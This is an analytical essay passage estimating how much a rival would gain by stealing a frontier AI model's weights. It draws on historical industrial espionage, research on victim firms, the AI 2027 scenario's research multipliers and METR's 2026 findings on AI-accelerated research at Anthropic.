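Most of the Gillis' argument concerns the work between stealing a design and having a working aircraft. A thief with a model's weights skips nearly all of that work, because the copy is exact and, once running, does whatever the original does. In the worked example, stealing a model cut the rival's lag by more than two thirds, whereas atomic spying shortened the Soviet delay by at most a third.

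IBM's software is a better precedent for a stolen checkpoint than the atomic bomb or the B-29 bomber, because Soviet users could run IBM's programs without knowing how to write them. But they first needed a compatible machine, which took years to build, and they had to copy again whenever IBM released something new.

A stolen checkpoint needs AI chips in the same way that the earlier technology needed a compatible machine. The Gillis describe a similar shortage in the Soviet navy, which learned from a spy ring how the United States made quiet submarine propellers but had no milling machines accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought suitable machines from the Japanese company Toshiba, with Norwegian control equipment, in breach of Western export rules. A shortage of equipment can therefore hold a thief back for years and then end with one illegal sale. Someone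 who stole a checkpoint would need far more chips than the Soviet navy needed milling machines, but even one shipment would let them run more copies of the model.

The argument about know-how applies in full to building the next model. A checkpoint, like an F-22, doesn't contain the unwritten skill of the people who made it. If AI were like jet engines, a thief could use the stolen model for many years without learning to build its successor.

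Catching up seems easier in AI than in jet engines. Followers have matched leading models within months, mostly without stealing weights, whereas China was still struggling with fighter engines decades after it started work on them. An AI team can test an idea on a small model without first making physical parts such as turbine blades. So the history supports the claim that stealing a file doesn't transfer the know-how behind it, but the delays in the Gillis' cases are a poor guide to how long a competent AI company would need to make up for the missing know-how.

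### What theft did to the victims

The worked example assumed that the developer keeps working at the same speed after a theft. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, found that companies often don't. They collected 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American firms, 80% of which benefited China. Within five years of a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research and development spending had each fallen by about 40%. Firms that spies had targeted unsuccessfully had no such decline, which is good evidence that the thefts caused it.

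A victim that cuts its research budget makes it easier for a rival to keep up. As a crude simplification, suppose that a developer's pace is proportional to its research spending. If the victim cut its spending by 40%, a rival that had been moving at half the victim's pace would move at 83% of it, even if the rival worked no faster than before.

That probably overstates the danger to an AI company. The losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, and Kao and Tadepalli infer that theft hurts most where the key technology is well established. A firm that depends on one paint formula has little left once a competitor has it. Frontier AI developers spend heavily on research, and their technology is still changing quickly. Even if a similar five-year decline did follow, most of it would come too late to affect a lead of a few months.

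The thieves gained surprisingly little. American exports in the affected sectors fell by 60% over ten years, but Chinese exports showed no net gain. That is a large fall to attribute to thefts from individual firms, and other changes in those industries may explain some of it. If this pattern is right, an AI developer could lose a lot of business to theft without any single rival catching up.

The victims also did not become noticeably more secretive. They patented with foreign inventors as often as before, and Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that the companies screened employees by perceived risk. Neither result measures computer security, but both are reasons to doubt Banerjee's assumption that a theft will make companies much more careful.

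### Which rivals gain most

Glitz and Meyersson found that a few high-quality items produced most of the benefit to East Germany, and that the benefit was particularly large in sectors where East German productivity was closer to West Germany's. In computers and electronics, East German productivity averaged about an eighth of the West German level, one of the widest gaps in the study. This may partly explain why so much stolen information helped that sector so little.

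This is compatible with the earlier arithmetic, in which distant rivals gain the most from stolen weights. That arithmetic counts the time a thief saves by running a finished model, which takes chips and moderate skill. The East German informants mostly sent information that somebody had to understand and apply, and an industry with good engineers and modern equipment could do more with it.

A government with no serious AI industry would therefore gain the most at first, then have trouble building on what it stole. A close follower such as Moonshot could make much better use of the training code and research notes, if it got those too. The finding about the frontier is thus mainly relevant to how fast a rival advances after the theft. It is also weak evidence about AI companies, because even the stronger East German industries were usually far behind their competitors, and none trailed by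 only a few months.

The thief most dangerous to the developer is probably one that has excellent researchers and plenty of chips but has fallen behind for some other reason, such as a failed training run. It would gain a lot from the weights immediately and, like the Soviet physicists, would know what to do next.

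## Scenarios in which the stolen model speeds up AI research

Tupolev's engineers learned a great deal from the American bombers that landed in the Soviet Union, but they still had to do all the engineering themselves. An AI model that is good at AI research can help develop its own successor, so whoever steals it gets a better starting point and may also improve faster from then on. The earlier calculation kept the relative pace *r* fixed after the theft, but stealing a model like this would change *r*.

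As far as the public knows, nobody has stolen such a model. The evidence is a detailed fictional scenario and some recent measurements of how much AI speeds up research at the companies that build it.

### The AI R&D progress multiplier

*AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, expresses the effect of AI on research as an AI R&D progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take, so a model that writes code ten times faster doesn't give a multiplier of 10 if researchers still have to wait for results.

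The multiplier covers only better algorithms. Kokotajlo and his co-authors attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms and the other half to growth in computing power, which continues at its normal rate. In simplified form:

overall speed-up = (multiplier + 1) / 2

A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress 5.5 times faster, which the scenario rounds to five.

A high multiplier can't last forever, because research has limits. Suppose the cost of training a certain model halves every year, and AI then raises the multiplier to 100. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days. If improvements run out after five to ten halvings for human and AI researchers alike, the AI researchers would reach that limit in 18 to 37 days.

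### The theft in *AI 2027*

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has 12% of the world's AI computing capacity. Stealing OpenBrain's model Agent-1 would speed up China's research by nearly 50%, but Chinese intelligence may get only one chance to steal a model, so it waits. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research. China steals Agent-2 in February.

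OpenBrain's own research keeps accelerating after the theft:

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's newest model | OpenBrain's multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, with Agent-4 planned | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

By August, DeepCent has trained the stolen model further and is two months behind OpenBrain. It has an AI research multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25, and 10% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with OpenBrain's 20%. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put DeepCent's pace at half of OpenBrain's, mainly because it has fewer chips.

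OpenBrain's American competitors are a rough comparison for DeepCent, since they start three to nine months behind OpenBrain and no theft by them appears in the story. In July they release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January, so they are still about six months behind. DeepCent has meanwhile cut its lag from six months to two.

The weights explain only part of that gain. Chinese spies pass on OpenBrain's secrets until August, when the US government wiretaps the company's employees and catches the last spy. By then China knows how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4. The Chinese government also merges the country's AI research into one project, and DeepCent's share of China's AI chips rises from almost half to nearly all. Agent-2 gave OpenBrain a multiplier of only 3, so DeepCent must have improved the stolen copy a lot to reach 10 with fewer chips. Russia steals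 secrets too, but it has no notable AI project and makes little use of them.

All of these numbers are assumptions, some better supported than others. For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They warn that their uncertainty grows substantially after that, and think progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. But no exercise can measure how much a model that doesn't exist would speed up research, so the multipliers of 10 and 25 are informed guesses, as is the two-month lag.

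The scenario is still useful for working out what would follow if its guesses were right. In it, stealing a model that triples the pace of research does not put DeepCent ahead, even though DeepCent has spies inside OpenBrain and government support.

### What holds the thief back

In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because testing ideas still takes chips and time. In June the company uses 6% of its computing capacity to run its AI researchers and 25% for their experiments.

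A formula of Greenblatt's makes it possible to estimate what a shortage of chips would cost a thief. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives it as:

progress in algorithms ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose a rival has stolen the developer's model, knows the developer's methods and has equally good staff, but has only a fraction *c* of the developer's chips. If people do nearly all the research, the two have the same labour, and the rival's pace relative to the developer's is *c*^0.45. If AI does all the research, the rival can also run only a fraction *c* as many AI researchers, so its relative pace is *c*^0.55 × *c*^0.45 = *c*.

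| Rival's chips, compared with the developer's | Relative pace if people do the research | Relative pace if AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| A tenth | 0.35 | 0.10 |

DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's chips and, in the scenario, progresses at about half of OpenBrain's pace. The table also suggests that chips will matter more as AI takes over research, because they will then run the AI researchers as well as the experiments. A company with a tenth of the developer's chips could steal a perfect AI researcher and still fall behind quickly. These figures are probably too low for a follower, because the formula leaves out copying, which has helped Chinese companies keep up with much less computing capacity. The formula's exponents are also rough estimates.

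OpenAI has published figures on what research agents cost to run. According to Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference compute a day by mid-August 2026, at customer prices. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 a day. A research staff of 1,000 with the same usage pattern would use at least $940,000 a day (400 people at $600 and 100 at $7,000, counting the other 500 as zero), or at least $235 million over 250 working days.

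A state or a big technology company could afford that, but a company like Z.ai, which spent $216 million on all its research computing in a year, could not. A thief with its own chips would pay less than the customer price.

Getting good research out of a model also takes practice. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a human worked, but this counts all running time, useful or not. More than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed a person to step in. Mink suggests that researchers who have learned how to set tasks and when to intervene may keep a head start even after others get the same model. Adaptation time would therefore be longer for research than for answering customers' questions, since a thief could have the model running within weeks but need months more to learn how to work with it.

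Meanwhile OpenBrain moves on to better models. It has Agent-3 a month after the theft, while DeepCent is still trying to run Agent-2 efficiently. OpenBrain also updates Agent-2's weights every day, so the version China stole is out of date within a day.

### Why a two-month lag may be a large one

The earlier formula for the lag assumed that the developer moves at a steady speed. If the developer is speeding up, the rival's lag in months can stay the same while the difference in capability grows. The lag holds steady if the rival moves as fast as the developer did when the developer was at the rival's present level. DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June. DeepCent therefore stays two months behind, at least for a while, even though OpenBrain is now moving two and a half times as fast as DeepCent.

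Multiplying the lag by the leader's multiplier over that period converts it into months of ordinary research, meaning what people could have done without AI:

- In mid-2026, six months at a multiplier of 1.5 to 2 comes to 9–12 months of ordinary research.
- In August 2027, two months at a multiplier that rises from 10 to 25 comes to 20–50 months, or about 35 if the rise is steady.

Between mid-2026 and August 2027, DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain shrinks to a third in calendar time but roughly triples in research progress. If better algorithms make computing power three times as effective each year, the mid-2026 gap equals a 2.6-fold difference in effective computing power (3^(10.5/12)), and the August 2027 gap equals a difference of about 25-fold (3^(35/12)). Diminishing returns could make the second figure smaller, but it would have to shrink a lot before a two-month lag at that speed mattered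 as little as one does now.

If OpenBrain stopped work completely in August, DeepCent would need three and a half months to catch up at its current multiplier, not two. But the gap can also close faster than people are used to. If a company stops work while its rival has a multiplier of 10, its lead shrinks by ten months' worth of ordinary research every month.

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, officials on both sides conclude that if AI is improving this fast, a lead of a few months might be enough to overwhelm an opponent's computer systems or threaten its nuclear deterrent. Some Chinese officials respond by proposing another theft, and others propose action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips.

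### How much AI speeds up research now

When *AI 2027* came out, a multiplier of 3 was a prediction about 2027. In November 2026 METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the most thorough outside study so far of how much AI speeds up a developer's work. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR doesn't accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

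A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on its models, chips and staff and interviewing about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's pace had doubled on well-defined tasks and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. The range is wide partly because the result depends on how METR analysed the test scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

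Much of the acceleration shows up only in models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz writes that somebody who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic's redactions also keep outsiders from checking METR's reasoning in detail.

Doubling the overall pace takes a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

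1. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so after several months the figure may have to be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Self-reports like this can easily be too high, but this one is close to an estimate based on the models' scores. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

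The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which they say is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. If someone trains such a model soon, they think China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe the weights.

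These forecasts shouldn't count as evidence separate from METR's report, which was the biggest single reason for them. The group's own model had also done badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%.

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips, because otherwise they would have more ideas than they could test. After allowing for this growth in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This matters for theft because a thief who takes the model does not get Anthropic's chips.

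Google DeepMind has made two statements that seem to conflict on whether AI is speeding up its research. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). On 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The statements could both be true, for instance if progress would otherwise have slowed or if AI's effect has grown since October. The first deserves more weight until Google DeepMind publishes figures, because it came from a safety report and the second came from an interview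 about new products.

How much a stolen model speeds up research also depends on what kind of research it can do. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were weaker where success was hard to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 chooses research directions about as well as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. If today's public models can't do that, a thief would still depend on its own researchers to decide what to try, though unreleased models may be better at it.

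### How much faster a thief could go

The findings at Anthropic suggest that a theft like the one in *AI 2027* is no longer far off. Under the scenario's rule, an overall speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to a multiplier of 2.4 ((2.4 + 1) / 2 = 1.7), somewhat below Agent-2's multiplier of 3. Lifland and colleagues' comparison puts Anthropic further along, at about April 2027 in the scenario, two months after the theft. Anthropic's best internal models may therefore be roughly as useful for research as the model China steals in the scenario.

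In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that some of them had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

However, a thief already has fairly good models of its own, so it would gain only the speed-up that the stolen model adds over the one it replaces. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) gives some idea of the size of such a gain from a small experiment. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

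A rival whose best model is about as good as Opus 4.6 could speed up its research by stealing Fable 5. If all its research labour became 1.8 times as productive and it got no new chips, its algorithmic progress would be 38% faster according to Greenblatt's formula (1.8^0.55 = 1.38). Its overall pace would rise by about 19% if algorithms account for half of progress, or by somewhat more if they account for most of it, as Kaplan says they have lately. In the earlier example with *r* = 0.5, the theft would raise *r* to about 0.6, and the rival would fall seven months behind again between months 13 and 14 instead of in month 11.

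That gain is modest, and the estimate comes from a pilot study of one task with a clear measure of success. The estimate may be too high, because the advantage would end once the thief had built or downloaded a model as good as Fable 5. Stealing today's released models would therefore speed up the thief's research only slightly and temporarily.

The effect would be much larger if the developer had a model far better at research than anything its rivals could use. In August 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier of 25 makes its overall progress 13 times as fast as without AI. A competitor still at Agent-2's multiplier of 3 would progress twice as fast as without AI, giving it an *r* of 0.15. DeepCent has a multiplier of 10 and an *r* of 0.42. The theft and the leaked secrets have nearly tripled its relative pace, but it would need an *r* above 1 to overtake OpenBrain.

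With half the chips, DeepCent is unlikely to catch up unless OpenBrain slows down. A thief with as many chips as the developer could catch up, because the stolen model would give it an equally large AI workforce, and its own researchers would only have to use that workforce slightly better than the developer does. At present, another large American company comes closer to having that many chips than any Chinese company does.
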